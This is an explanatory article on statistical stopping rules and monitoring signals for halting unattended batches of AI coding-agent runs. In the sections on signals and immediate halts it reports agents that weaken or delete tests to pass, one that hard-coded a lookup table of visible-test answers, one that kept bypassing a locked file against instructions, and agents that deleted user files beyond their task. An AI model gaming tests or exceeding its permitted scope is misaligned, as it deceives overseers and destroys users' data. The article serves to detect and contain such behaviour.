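# Sequential stopping rules for halting batches of unattended agent tasks

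## Batches, drift and the decision to stop

A sequential stopping rule is a procedure, fixed in advance, for deciding after each new observation whether to continue or stop. Factories have long used such rules to catch a machine that has slipped out of adjustment before it spoils a day's output. The same problem now arises with AI agents, language models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, for instance by editing code and running tests until they pass. People often leave hundreds of these tasks to run unattended, and a stopping rule can take the place of someone who would have noticed the work going wrong.

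A *run* is one agent's attempt at one task, from start to final result. A *batch* is a set of runs that someone launches together or in a queue, without a person checking each one.

### What a batch looks like

The simplest kind of batch is a short script. Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, describes one for converting 2,000 Python files. The user has the agent list the files, writes a loop that starts a fresh agent on each one, corrects the instructions after seeing what goes wrong with the first two or three, and then runs the loop over the rest. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips*, a built-in command now divides a large change among dozens or hundreds of agents, each working in its own copy of the code.

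Bigger projects work in much the same way. In a guide to code migrations, which move a program from one programming language to another, Anthropic describes two by its own staff. Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a JavaScript toolkit, to the Rust language. The job covered 1,448 files and produced a million lines of code in under two weeks, for about $165,000 at list prices. Mike Krieger moved a Python program to TypeScript over a weekend with hundreds of agents, and an automated cycle of tests and repairs ran overnight for four nights in a row. The guide recommends a purely mechanical queue in which a script checks the disk for output files, treats any missing file as pending, and assigns the pending files to agents.

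Nobody can read the results of such a batch as they arrive. If 400 tasks finish over an eight-hour night, one finishes every 72 seconds on average, and reviewing them all takes 67 hours at ten minutes each. Stripe's *Minions*, an account of the payments company's unattended coding agents, lists developer attention among the firm's most constrained resources. People at Stripe still review every change before it enters the codebase, and by the second part of *Minions* that meant more than 1,300 agent-written changes a week. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of other projects in which many AI-generated changes received no review. It also cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

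An extra 11.8% is tolerable, but the timing is a harder problem. Suppose a batch of 400 starts at midnight and something breaks at two. By the time the first person arrives at eight, the fault has affected 300 runs, and even the most careful review can only identify them, too late to prevent them.

### Ending a run, rejecting a result, halting a batch

"Stopping an agent" can mean three different things, and tools and guides often use the same words for all of them.

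A run ends when its agent finishes or gives up. Stripe's agents get at most two rounds of the company's full automated tests; if the second round fails, the branch goes back to a person. Software Mansion's *Designing Loops*, a practitioner's guide, suggests that an agent should usually stop and explain itself once the same check has failed twice for the same reason.

Rejecting a result means refusing the output of a run that has already ended. This decision can be separate from the decision to stop the run. For example, Claude Code lets users attach a script that keeps the agent from finishing until a check passes, but if the script blocks the agent eight times in a row, the software ends the turn anyway. The work still fails the check, so someone has to discard it.

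Halting a batch means launching no further tasks because the runs, taken together, no longer behave as they did. A sequential stopping rule uses evidence from finished runs to make this decision about tasks that no agent has yet attempted. How individual runs end and whether their results pass the check don't settle it. A batch with 80 rejected results out of 400 may be behaving normally if the tasks are hard and one in five always fails. Conversely, a batch may need halting even though every run ends normally and passes its check, for example because the agents have begun to weaken the tests.

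Anthropic's migration guide similarly advises engineers to leave individual failures to the automated repair agents and watch for patterns. But an unattended batch has no engineer watching for those patterns.

### What can change midway

*Drift* is a lasting change in how runs behave, as opposed to the ordinary variation between runs. The run at which drift begins is the *change point*. Whoever watches the batch doesn't know where the change point is, or whether there is one. Drift can have several causes.

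The most obvious source of drift is the model service. Claude Code has an option, described in Anthropic's command-line reference, that switches to another model when the first choice is overloaded or unavailable, so high demand can move part of a night's work to a weaker model. Changes by the vendor can also reduce quality, as Claude Code users found for a period in 2026.

The agent software, the program around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and limits, can also change during a batch. The same reference ties dozens of behaviours to particular version numbers. For example, Claude Code stops background subagents at the spending cap only from version 2.1.217. If an update arrives between run 150 and run 151, the second half of the batch uses a different agent under the same name.

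The test environment can fail even when the agents are working as well as before. protoLabs' *Reliability & recovery patterns*, which documents an automated coding pipeline, lists a model service outage and a broken build on the main branch as examples of such systemic problems. When the build is broken, even correct work fails its tests.

Earlier runs can also change later ones through shared files, often by design. In the Anthropic migrations, when reviewers catch the same mistake in several files, a new sentence goes into a common rulebook that every later agent follows. The protoLabs pipeline writes a guidance file after three failures of the same kind, and it gives each new run short reflections from up to three related tasks that have finished. These notes should improve the work, but a mistaken note also reaches later runs and affects them for as long as the file exists. Stripe gives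 each agent a separate machine, which keeps agents from interfering with one another's changes, but the agents still read common rule files.

Finally, the mix of tasks can change during a batch. Migrations often process files in order of dependency, so tasks late in the queue may differ from those at the start. Suppose half the tasks are easy and fail 10% of the time, and the other half are hard and fail 30% of the time. If the tasks are shuffled, the failure rate holds steady at 20%. If the easy half runs first, the rate triples at the midpoint even though the agents have not got worse. Shuffling the queue removes this problem where dependencies allow it.

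### One failure and many

The running example is a batch of 400 tasks. Each run has a 20% chance of failing its check when nothing is wrong and a 40% chance after drift. The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic simple, and we assume for now that runs fail independently.

A healthy batch of this kind produces about 80 failures, so a single failure is common, and it is only twice as likely after drift (40%) as before it (20%). If the estimated chance that drift has already begun is 1%, one more failure should raise it to about 2%. A success then lowers the estimate, since successes are three quarters as likely after drift as before.

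Twenty runs are more informative. A healthy batch has eight or more failures in twenty runs about 3% of the time, and a drifted batch about 58% of the time. Persistent excess failures distinguish drift from a temporary fault. A five-minute network fault may make several runs fail in a row, but the failure rate returns to normal once the fault clears. Drift, by definition, doesn't clear by itself, so every further run adds evidence of it.

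### Testing a hypothesis and detecting a change

Deciding whether to halt a batch differs from an ordinary statistical test, which starts from a fixed hypothesis, for instance that an agent fails 20% of its tasks. In that test, the experimenter chooses a sample size, collects the sample, and checks once whether the data fit the hypothesis. The test assumes a single failure rate for the whole sample.

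Some sequential methods keep that last assumption but drop the fixed sample size. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, the UK AI Security Institute's tool for tests of model ability. It ends sampling once the credible interval, the range that probably contains the true score, is narrow enough or has stopped changing. In the institute's trials it saved between 57% and 97% of planned runs without affecting the score estimates. This works very well if the score is constant, but if the failure rate in the standing example doubles halfway through, an interval around the overall rate will narrow around roughly 30%, which is not the rate in either half of the batch. UK AISI's *Early Stopping* documents a related feature that also saves computation, by skipping the remaining repetitions of a question once the answers are consistent.

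Detecting a change is a different problem. Runs fail with probability 0.2 before the change point τ and 0.4 from τ onwards. The change might come at any run from 1 to 400, or never. After each result, the rule has to test whether the change has already happened, even though the run to start counting from is unknown.

Counting failures from the start of the batch dilutes the evidence of drift. If drift begins at run 300 of 400, the batch ends with about 100 failures instead of the 80 expected from a healthy one, so the overall failure rate rises only from 20% to 25%. Counting only recent runs avoids the dilution but creates many chances for a false alarm. Suppose a batch is divided into twenty blocks of twenty runs and halted whenever a block contains eight failures. Each healthy block has only a 3% chance of triggering a halt, but the chance that at least one of twenty healthy blocks does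 so is 48%.

Two quantities describe how well a rule works. A *false stop* is an alarm that halts a batch in which nothing has drifted. *Detection delay* is the number of runs completed between the change point and the alarm. If drift begins at run 200 and the alarm comes at run 230, the delay is 30 runs. In the standing example, those 30 runs contain about 12 failures instead of the usual 6, and someone may have to recheck the 18 that passed.

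Requiring more evidence before stopping reduces any given rule's false stops but lengthens the delay when there is a real fault. How much evidence to require depends on the harm each error does. A false stop at two in the morning wastes the rest of the night, though a resumable queue like the one in Anthropic's migrations can preserve the finished work. A long delay wastes computation and, if later tasks build on earlier ones, spreads the fault.

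### Rules in common use

Current agent tools rely mostly on caps and breakers. A cap limits what a run may consume. Software Mansion's guide requires a hard cap for every unattended loop, but the tools don't always supply one. Claude Code has no default limit on turns, and its optional dollar cap is approximate because spending can exceed it. A freeCodeCamp tutorial shows how to build a stricter version, which has default limits of 5 turns and 15,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) and checks both before each call to the model.

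Caps limit the loss from any one run, but they are poor at detecting drift. A five-dollar cap on each of 400 runs still permits up to $2,000 of useless work, and an agent that has begun to give up early will cost less than a healthy one, so a cap won't catch it.

A software circuit breaker counts failures and trips at a threshold. Several tools publish their breaker settings. ralph-starter's *Circuit Breaker* monitors a single agent running in a loop, and PraisonAI's *Tool circuit breaker* monitors one of an agent's tools. Anthropic's *Permission modes* covers a safety classifier that blocks risky actions in Claude Code. For whole batches, protoLabs has a breaker on its task queue, and UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes the failure threshold in Inspect, the institute's evaluation software.

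| Tool | What it counts | Default threshold | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| ralph-starter | Failed cycles within one run | 3 in a row, or 5 of the same error | The run |
| PraisonAI | Failed calls to one tool | 5 in a row | Calls to that tool, for 60 seconds |
| Anthropic (Claude Code) | Actions that the classifier blocks | 3 in a row, or 20 in total | Automatic approval in an interactive session; nothing in an unattended one |
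| protoLabs | Failed tasks in the queue | 2 within 60 seconds | The queue, for 5 minutes |
| UK AISI (Inspect) | Samples that crash | 1 | The whole evaluation |

In Claude Code, repeated blocks bring back the permission prompts if a person is at the keyboard. In an unattended run, the blocked action doesn't go ahead, but the agent keeps working.

ralph-starter's breaker is the most carefully specified of the five. A success resets the count of consecutive failures but not the tally of identical errors, and the software strips out line numbers and memory addresses so that the same error counts as the same wherever it occurs. Users can pick stricter or looser settings by type of work; for database migrations a single failure trips the breaker. All of this is sensible for an agent stuck in a loop. Moved up to the level of a batch, "three in a row" becomes much less sensible, because a healthy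 batch that fails one task in five will produce such streaks by chance.

The protoLabs breaker does act on a queue, and it is meant for sudden outages. (Elsewhere, the same documentation gives its threshold as three consecutive failures.) In the standing example, a healthy batch has a failure about every six minutes over eight hours. If those failures occur at random times, two will fall within sixty seconds of each other often enough for the rule to pause the queue around ten times a night. Doubling the number of agents working in parallel would cause more false pauses, because failures would arrive twice as fast with no change in the quality of the work.

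Inspect lets users replace its default with a count or a share, such as 10% of all samples. The threshold applies to software errors, so an agent that returns wrong answers without an error never triggers it. A limit on total failures would be slow even if it counted wrong answers. In the standing example, a healthy batch produces 80 failures, so the limit might be set at 100. If drift begins at run 200, the batch has had about 40 failures by then and needs about 150 more runs to reach 100. If drift begins at run 300, the batch is likely to finish before the limit does any good.

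None of the five defaults depends on the tasks' normal failure rate, either. Three failures in a row would be alarming in a batch where 2% of tasks normally fail and unremarkable in one where 30% do, but the breaker trips at the same point in both.

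## Choosing signals from test results and diffs

A stopping rule needs a signal from each finished run, either a number or a yes-or-no result. For coding tasks, test results and diffs are better sources than the errors and blocked actions that most of the breakers above count. Tests run the new code and compare its behaviour with what a programmer expected, and a diff lists the lines a run added, removed or changed.

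A good signal arrives soon after the run ends, because every run that finishes in the meantime adds to the detection delay. It changes when the quality of the work changes. It stays steady when nothing is wrong, since a signal that varies a lot in a healthy batch needs many more runs to show a change in quality. An agent also can't easily satisfy it without doing the task. An agent's own report of success is available immediately but unreliable. A revert, where someone later undoes the agent's change, is hard to game but can come weeks late. None of the signals below has all four properties, so most batches need more than one.

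### What a test run reports

The running example uses pass or fail as its signal, which is a sensible default. The result is available as soon as the tests finish, and it counts a one-line fix and a thousand-line feature equally, so no single task dominates. But it omits detail, since a run that fails one of 300 tests counts the same as one that fails all of them.

The share of tests passed keeps that detail, but its values bunch at 0% and 100% because code that doesn't compile fails every test. A task with three tests also has only four possible values. The share is worth using when tasks are so large that almost no run passes every test. The pass rate is then already near zero and can't fall much further, but the average share can still drop, for example from 90% to 70%.

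Regressions, which are new failures in tests that used to pass, should be counted separately. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, requires the tests that expose the bug to start passing and the tests that already passed to keep passing (Ding, Tong and colleagues, *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, 2026). An agent that can't solve a hard task leaves the bug in place but need not break anything else, so the regression rate should depend less on task difficulty than the pass rate does. This helps when the mix of tasks changes during the night. A broken main branch also makes old tests fail, but running the tests on the untouched code before the agent starts identifies those failures so that they can be ignored.

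A timeout can point to a hung service or to new code that loops forever, but it is recorded only when the time limit expires. With a one-hour limit, about fifty other runs in the standing example finish before a hung one times out. A slow machine can also cause timeouts when nothing is broken, though this may matter less than one would expect. Ding and colleagues reran the tests for 1,929 archived agent results, first on four processors and then on a quarter of one. No test run timed out, and the slower setting changed the majority verdict in only two cases, both of which had been unstable on the faster setting. The tests came from three Python projects, so heavier tests could behave differently.

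### Flaky tests and reruns

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others even though the code hasn't changed. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research that attributes 2% to 16% of test failures in large software projects to flaky tests. If the same range held in the standing example, between 2 and 13 of the 80 failures in a healthy batch would be unrelated to the agents. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that a test's code often doesn't contain enough information to show whether the test is flaky, because flakiness also depends on the environment in which the test runs.

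Test verdicts can vary little between reruns in a frozen environment. When Ding and colleagues ran each of their 1,929 cases three times on the same setup, the three verdicts agreed in all but two cases. Changes to the environment altered more verdicts. In 23 cases (1.2%), every rerun contradicted the archived verdict. Nine of these involved tests that fetch a web address, which the sealed containers couldn't reach, and seven followed a revision of the list of required tests. The other seven contradictions, all on one task, disappeared on a second machine for unknown reasons. Rebuilding the container images changed another 16 majority verdicts. Rerunning a test helps with random failures but not with an unreachable web address.

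Many teams rerun failed tests automatically and accept a pass on the second try. This changes the baseline, meaning the estimated behaviour of runs when nothing is wrong. Suppose the agents' work is wrong in 16% of runs and always fails, while correct work fails 5% of the time through flakiness. Without reruns, the failure rate is

0.16 + 0.84 × 0.05 = 20.2%.

With one rerun, correct work has to fail twice. If the two failures are independent, the rate becomes

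0.16 + 0.84 × 0.05² = 16.2%.

Over 400 runs that is 65 failures instead of 81. If a team measures its baseline without reruns and then switches them on for the night, real drift can add 16 failures before the total even reaches the baseline. Measuring the baseline with reruns and then running the batch without them makes a healthy batch look as if it had got worse.

Reruns can also hide the fault that the rule should catch. If the test environment decays and the flake rate rises from 5% to 30%, the failure rate reaches 41% without reruns but only 24% with one rerun. Similarly, if an intermittent bug in the agents' code makes a test fail half the time, one rerun lowers the chance of catching it from 50% to 25%. It is therefore useful to record both the first verdict and the last. The share of runs that fail and then pass is also a signal, and it rises from 4% to 18% in the example of the decaying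 environment.

Some teams remove flaky tasks. Ding and colleagues point out that this changes the population under study, so a baseline that excludes flaky tasks fits only a batch that excludes them too. Flakiness can also build up during a batch. Static analysis in *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) flagged tests written by agents as possibly flaky more often than tests written by people (an average rate of 0.435 against 0.301), mainly because the agents' tests used random values and touched the file system. Most of those flags are unconfirmed. Still, if run 50 adds a flaky test to the shared suite, run 200 may fail because of it. Grading every run against the test suite as it stood at the start of the batch avoids this.

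### How much a pass can hide

In March 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published a study of how people judge code that has passed its tests. Four active maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes) for three Python projects. The pull requests came from five models and covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. Reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each pull request.

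To account for maintainers' strictness, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and they approved 68%. After METR adjusted for this, the models' approval rate was 24 percentage points below their test pass rate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Roughly half of the models' changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some were rejected for style, but others broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

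The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far from current. For a stopping rule, the size of the gap matters less than whether it can change. A constant gap does no harm, because drift would still show as a change in the pass rate. But in METR's data the gap ranged from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest, and the kinds of error behind it also changed between models. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the pass rate rose sharply, but so did the number of patches that passed the tests even though the maintainer found the core function broken. A batch that switched models halfway could therefore show a better pass rate while containing more of the worst kind of error.

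Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured a similar gap without human reviewers. They gave agents 30 programs to build from scratch, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see and run one set of tests, which checked features one at a time. A second, held-out set combined the same features without adding requirements. For a database, the visible tests tried joining, grouping and filtering separately, and a held-out test might use all three in one query. The gap was the share of visible tests passed minus the share of held-out tests passed.

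Every model came close to a full score on the visible tests, but the held-out scores varied widely. One SQL database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, because the agent had written a separate handler for each feature and the handlers couldn't share information. In the most extreme case, an agent asked for a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line lookup table, which scored 97% on the visible tests and zero on the held-out ones. The same search had earlier produced a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out ones, but dropped it in favour of the table. Deliberate exploits like this were rare, and much less common than features that worked alone but failed together.

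The gap's 90th percentile also rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. For programs under 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 points, which is closer to what a batch of ordinary tasks would face.

The finding most relevant to drift is that weaker models matched stronger ones on the visible tests but fell well behind on the held-out tests. If a service moves a batch to a weaker model overnight, the visible pass rate could stay the same while the held-out pass rate drops. Adding more visible tests is not a reliable substitute for held-out tests. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap between visible and held-out pass rates fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler.

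Held-out tests have to be stored where no agent can read them, and a script copies them in after the agent has finished. Nobody should feed the failures back into a shared rulebook during the night, because later agents would then be working towards the hidden tests. A held-out test can also reject good work if it requires a particular function name or error message. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding benchmark from the company Cognition that addresses this by having a language model adapt the tests to each solution. In a batch, the model adapting the tests could itself drift, so tests of outward behaviour are safer.

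Sometimes a pass carries almost no information because the tests never ran the new code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that existing tests executed 61.5% of the lines that agents had changed in Java projects and only 27.0% in Python projects. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they executed none of the changed lines. Agents' own tests may cover the new code, but they often use mocks, stand-ins for real components that return preset answers. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' test commits (saved sets of changes that touch tests) add mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. FrontierCode runs the agent's new tests on the old code and requires them to fail, because a new test that passes on the unfixed code hasn't tested the fix.

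### What a diff can show

Diffs are available the moment a run ends, even when no test covers the change.

**Lines changed.** Agents that have begun to give up early tend to leave small diffs, and agents that rewrite whole files leave large ones. But size also depends on habits that have little to do with quality. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 7,660 agent patches that had passed their tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, but 61% of the extra edits were in test files and 13% in documentation. On code alone, the ratio was 0.86. It therefore makes sense to count lines of code separately from tests and documentation. Switching to a new agent can also shift the count. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found median pull requests of 61 to 495 changed lines across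 five agents in 2024 and 2025.

Goel and colleagues also measured how much of the code was unnecessary by reverting each block of a patch in turn and rerunning the tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. By that standard, 11% of the code blocks in an average SWE-bench Verified patch were unneeded. The share differed between models and was unrelated to their pass rates, so it might reveal a change of model that the pass rate doesn't show. The method requires an extra test run per block, or four to five per patch in their data. It can also count useful code as unneeded if the tests don't cover it. The tests still passed without a third of the developers' own code blocks.

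**Files outside the task's scope.** FrontierCode checks each patch against lists of files that the agent may or may not touch, and can also limit the number of files and the growth in lines. These lists are easy to write for a migration, because each task has a source file and a target file. In bug fixing, nobody knows the right files beforehand. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) has a usable rule for that case, which exempts the imports, helper functions and type definitions that the target function needs in order to work. A rise in edits that aren't exempt suggests that agents have started to overreach, but a reorganised folder or a run of tasks that need shared changes would cause the same rise.

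**Edited or deleted tests.** An agent can make a failing test pass by weakening it, but most edits to tests are harmless. In Goel and colleagues' data, 81.5% of patches on SWE-bench Verified edited a test file, so flagging every such edit is useless on its own. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed base rates from 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects. Roughly 4% to 5% of those written with agents deleted a test, and large changes did so more often. When pull requests written with agents modified an existing test, they removed at least one assertion (a statement that makes the test fail if a result is wrong) 14.0% of the time, almost exactly the human rate. Many of these removals were harmless, because rewording an assertion counts as removing it.

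At a 4% rate, about 16 runs in a healthy batch of 400 will delete tests, so a rule should accumulate deletions rather than halt on one. A test losing its last remaining check is a stronger signal, because fewer than one in 10,000 agent modifications did that in a typical project. These pull requests had all passed review before merging, so an unattended batch may well produce more weakened tests than they suggest.

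An agent can also disable or weaken checks by marking a test as "skip", adding a comment that silences a warning, or lowering a required score in the project's settings. A single text search of the diff finds most of these changes. A rising count suggests that agents are passing checks by weakening them. Some tasks require such changes, such as a migration that retires an old style checker, so the task list should specify which settings may change.

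**Empty diffs.** *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) includes a category of provider-side failures in which the agent generated no code. An exhausted quota or a model outage would produce empty diffs in a batch. If 1% of healthy runs leave an empty diff, the chance that three given runs in a row do so is one in a million, compared with 1 in 125 for three ordinary failures at a 20% failure rate. This makes consecutive empty diffs an unusually clear signal, but healthy runs can also produce them when the tasks have already been done, and duplicate tasks are often next to each other in a queue. A function body that contains only a "not implemented" marker should count as empty too.

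**Near-identical diffs across tasks.** When different bugs receive the same patch, the agents may have found a shortcut, or a cache may be serving old answers. A script can replace names and numbers with placeholders and then count how many diffs match an earlier one. In a migration that applies one mechanical change to 2,000 files, the diffs should be nearly identical, so a fall in similarity would be the warning sign.

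**Later reverts.** Kraishan followed merged pull requests for 90 days. Projects reverted 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% of those by Devin, another coding agent, and 11.5% of those by humans. He identified reverts from commit messages, so he missed code that people rewrote without mentioning a revert. Tracking follow-up fixes catches some of these rewrites. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an analysis that found people modify agent code less often than human code, but their changes to agent code are more often corrections. Review decisions come sooner than reverts but depend heavily on the type of work. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes and 55% of their performance improvements.

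All of this comes too late to stop the current batch, but it helps a team choose signals. The team can look back over old batches and see which fast signals had changed in the runs that people later reverted.

### Putting diff size on a chart

Yes/no signals are easy to chart because their average is a rate. Diff size is harder to chart because most diffs are small and a few are enormous.

Suppose the base-10 logarithm of a healthy diff's size follows a bell curve with mean 1.8 and standard deviation 0.5. The median diff then has 63 lines. The mean is about 122 lines, because large diffs pull it up, and the standard deviation is about 203. A common rule sets limits three standard deviations either side of the mean, which here gives about −490 and 730 lines. The lower limit is useless because no diff has fewer than zero lines. The upper limit is too low because about one healthy run in 60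 exceeds it by chance, compared with about one in 740 if the sizes themselves followed a bell curve.

Taking the logarithm fixes both limits. Three standard deviations either side of 1.8 gives 0.3 and 3.3, or 2 lines and 2,000 lines. Extreme diffs also affect the average much less. One diff of 10,000 lines raises the average of twenty runs by almost 500 lines, but it raises the average logarithm by only 0.11, about as much as ordinary variation. Zero has no logarithm, so the usual remedy is to add one line to every diff first, as Milanese and colleagues do in part of their analysis. In a batch, counting empty diffs separately is better because they mean something different. When the task size is known, the logarithm of a ratio is better still. In a migration, for example, dividing new lines by old lines removes much of the variation between short and long files.

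Diff sizes can be monitored by rank without assuming that they follow a bell curve. A new diff's rank is the share of 200 diffs from healthy runs that are smaller than it, so if 40 are smaller, the rank is 0.20. As long as nothing changes, ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the shape of the original distribution, and a string of low ranks means that diffs are shrinking. Kraishan used rank-based tests because his measures also had an irregular distribution, with many zeros and a few huge values. The drawback is that every diff above the largest reference diff gets the same rank, whether it has 5,000 lines or 500,000.

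The simplest option is to flag diffs above some size. In the example, 5% of healthy diffs exceed about 420 lines. If drift doubles the size of every diff, the share above 420 rises to about 15%. Twenty runs would then produce three flags on average instead of one, but a healthy batch produces three or more about 8% of the time. The average base-10 logarithm of diff size over the same twenty runs would rise by 0.30, and a rise that large happens by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Because a flag discards information, it takes longer to detect drift. However, it is easy to understand and can go on the same kind of chart as failures.

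### Events that should halt the batch at once

FrontierCode divides its criteria into blockers, which fail a patch, and non-blockers, which only lower its score. Signals for a batch need a similar division. Halting on one occurrence makes sense if the event almost never happens in healthy runs and a single repeat would do more harm than losing a night's work. Deleting files outside the workspace (the folder the agent is supposed to work in), using credentials that nobody gave the agent, and changing the files that control the batch all meet both conditions.

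Test results won't reveal when an agent goes beyond its instructions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often coding agents did so in about 7,500 runs of 500 harmless-looking tasks. In one task, the user asked Claude Code to tidy a folder of five files. It deleted everything, including the only copy of a set of production passwords, and the run still counted as a success because the rubbish was gone. Agents from three products overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model, while OpenHands, whose agent stops to ask, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. The researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents, so an ordinary batch should have lower rates. On paired tasks, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the prompt didn't state the permitted scope and in none when it did.

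However, agents don't always follow written rules. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) gave three models a file that was locked against editing. Once the project's instructions prohibited bypassing the lock, two of the models stopped bypassing it, but Kimi K3 continued.

An ordinary diff doesn't show deletions outside the project folder either. Qu and colleagues compared snapshots of the file system from before and after each run. They also logged calls to the agents' built-in file tools as well as shell commands, because the built-in tools bypass the shell. A batch needs similar monitoring to detect these deletions.

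A halt between runs may still come too late for the run that caused the damage. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that a developer lost the files to Claude Code. Only permissions and isolation, which block the action itself, can prevent the first such loss. The halt is worth having because the cause often persists and could affect the tasks still in the queue. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* traces the loss to junctions, which are links that make a folder stored in one place appear in another. Any later run that cleaned up a folder with such a link could repeat the loss. In a separate case, Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* names an automatic switch to another model as a possible contributor. A batch that had made the same switch would carry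 that risk into every remaining run.

Only a few detectors, all with very low false-alarm rates, should be able to halt a batch on a single event. A detector that fires by mistake in one healthy run per thousand has a 33% chance of stopping a healthy batch of 400 runs. At one in ten thousand, the chance is 4%. Events from less reliable detectors should be counted with the other accumulating signals. When a team runs several charts at once, each accumulating signal adds its own false stops.

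| Signal | Drift it can reveal | Innocent cause | Arrives | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Weaker model, faulty update, broken environment | Harder tasks, new rerun policy | When tests finish | Accumulate |
| Share of tests passed | Decline on very large tasks | Stricter or fewer tests | When tests finish | Accumulate |
| Old tests that now fail | Careless edits, broken main branch | Flaky tests, intended changes in behaviour | When tests finish | Accumulate |
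| Fails, then passes on rerun | Decaying test environment | Flaky tests added by earlier runs | After the rerun | Accumulate |
| Timeouts | Hung service, endless loops | Slow machine, longer test suite | After the time limit | Accumulate |
| Held-out tests | Work that satisfies only the visible tests | Tests that insist on exact names or wording | When tests finish | Accumulate |
| Lines of code changed | Giving up early, needless rewriting | Task size, new agent version | At once | Accumulate the logarithm or rank |
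| Files outside scope | Overreach | Tasks that need shared changes | At once | Accumulate |
| Deleted tests, removed assertions | Weakened tests | Removed features, reworded checks | At once | Accumulate |
| Tests left with no check | Weakened tests | Checks moved into a helper function | At once | Halt if rare in the baseline |
| Disabled checks | Passing the gate by lowering it | Retired tools or rules | At once | Accumulate |
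| Empty diffs and stubs | Outage, exhausted quota, giving up | Duplicate or finished tasks | At once | Accumulate; a few in a row suffice |
| Near-identical diffs | Shortcuts, stale cache | Mechanical migrations | At once | Accumulate |
| Reverts and follow-up fixes | Faults that every fast signal missed | Changed plans | Days to months | Use to choose faster signals |
| Deletion outside the workspace | Overreach, faulty tools | Temporary files in an unlisted folder | During the run, if logged | Halt on one |

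## Setting the baseline for healthy runs

Each of these signals means little without a known normal value. Designers of control charts therefore first estimate normal behaviour from past observations (phase 1), then compare new observations with that estimate (phase 2). According to *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011), people usually ignore the error in the phase 1 estimate, although it greatly affects how often a chart gives false alarms.

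For a batch of agent tasks, phase 1 means collecting finished runs that used the same model, agent software, tests and rerun policy as the coming batch. The team should remove runs spoiled by a known fault, such as a broken main branch, but keep unexplained failures. Dropping 20 unexplained failures from a baseline with 100 failures in 500 runs would lower the estimated failure rate from 20% to about 17%, which would make a healthy batch look slightly worse than normal.

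### What 50 or 500 runs can establish

Suppose a team sees 10 failures in 50 baseline runs. Its best estimate of the failure rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well, is 11% to 33%. With 100 failures in 500 runs, the interval is 17% to 24%. Ten times as many runs make the interval only about three times narrower, because its width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

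This affects the chance of a false stop under the earlier rule, which halts a batch when any of its twenty blocks of twenty runs has too many failures. The team uses its estimated failure rate to calculate the chance of a false stop over the whole batch, and picks the lowest limit that keeps this at 6% or less. If it knew that the true rate was 20%, it would halt at ten failures in a block, and the chance of a false stop would be 5%. The table shows what happens when the true rate is 20% but the team has only 50 baseline runs from which to estimate it.

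| Failures in 50 baseline runs | Estimated rate | Failures in a block that halt the batch | Actual chance of a false stop | Average delay if the rate rises to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 7 | 84% | 27 runs |
| 7 | 14% | 9 | 18% | 49 runs |
| 10 | 20% | 10 | 5% | 82 runs |
| 14 | 28% | 12 | 0.2% | 354 runs |

Chance alone can plausibly produce the top and bottom rows. Fifty runs at a true failure rate of 20% produce five or fewer failures about 5% of the time, and fourteen or more about 11% of the time. In the bottom row, the average delay is nearly as long as the batch, so the rule has almost no effect and the team doesn't know it. With 500 baseline runs, the limit is ten or eleven failures about 95% of the time, which gives a 5% or 1% chance of a false stop.

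Averages hide this problem. In a healthy process, the limit of seven gives a false alarm every 230 runs on average, and the limit of twelve gives one about every 200,000. The mean of those two figures is about 100,000 runs, which sounds very safe but is far longer than the team with the limit of seven can expect. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) makes the same distinction between a chart's performance averaged over all possible baselines and its performance with the one baseline a factory has. Estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even when they raise the average run length (ARL), the mean number of observations before an alarm. The review's alternative is to set a minimum acceptable run length and choose limits so that only a small share of possible baselines would fall short of it.

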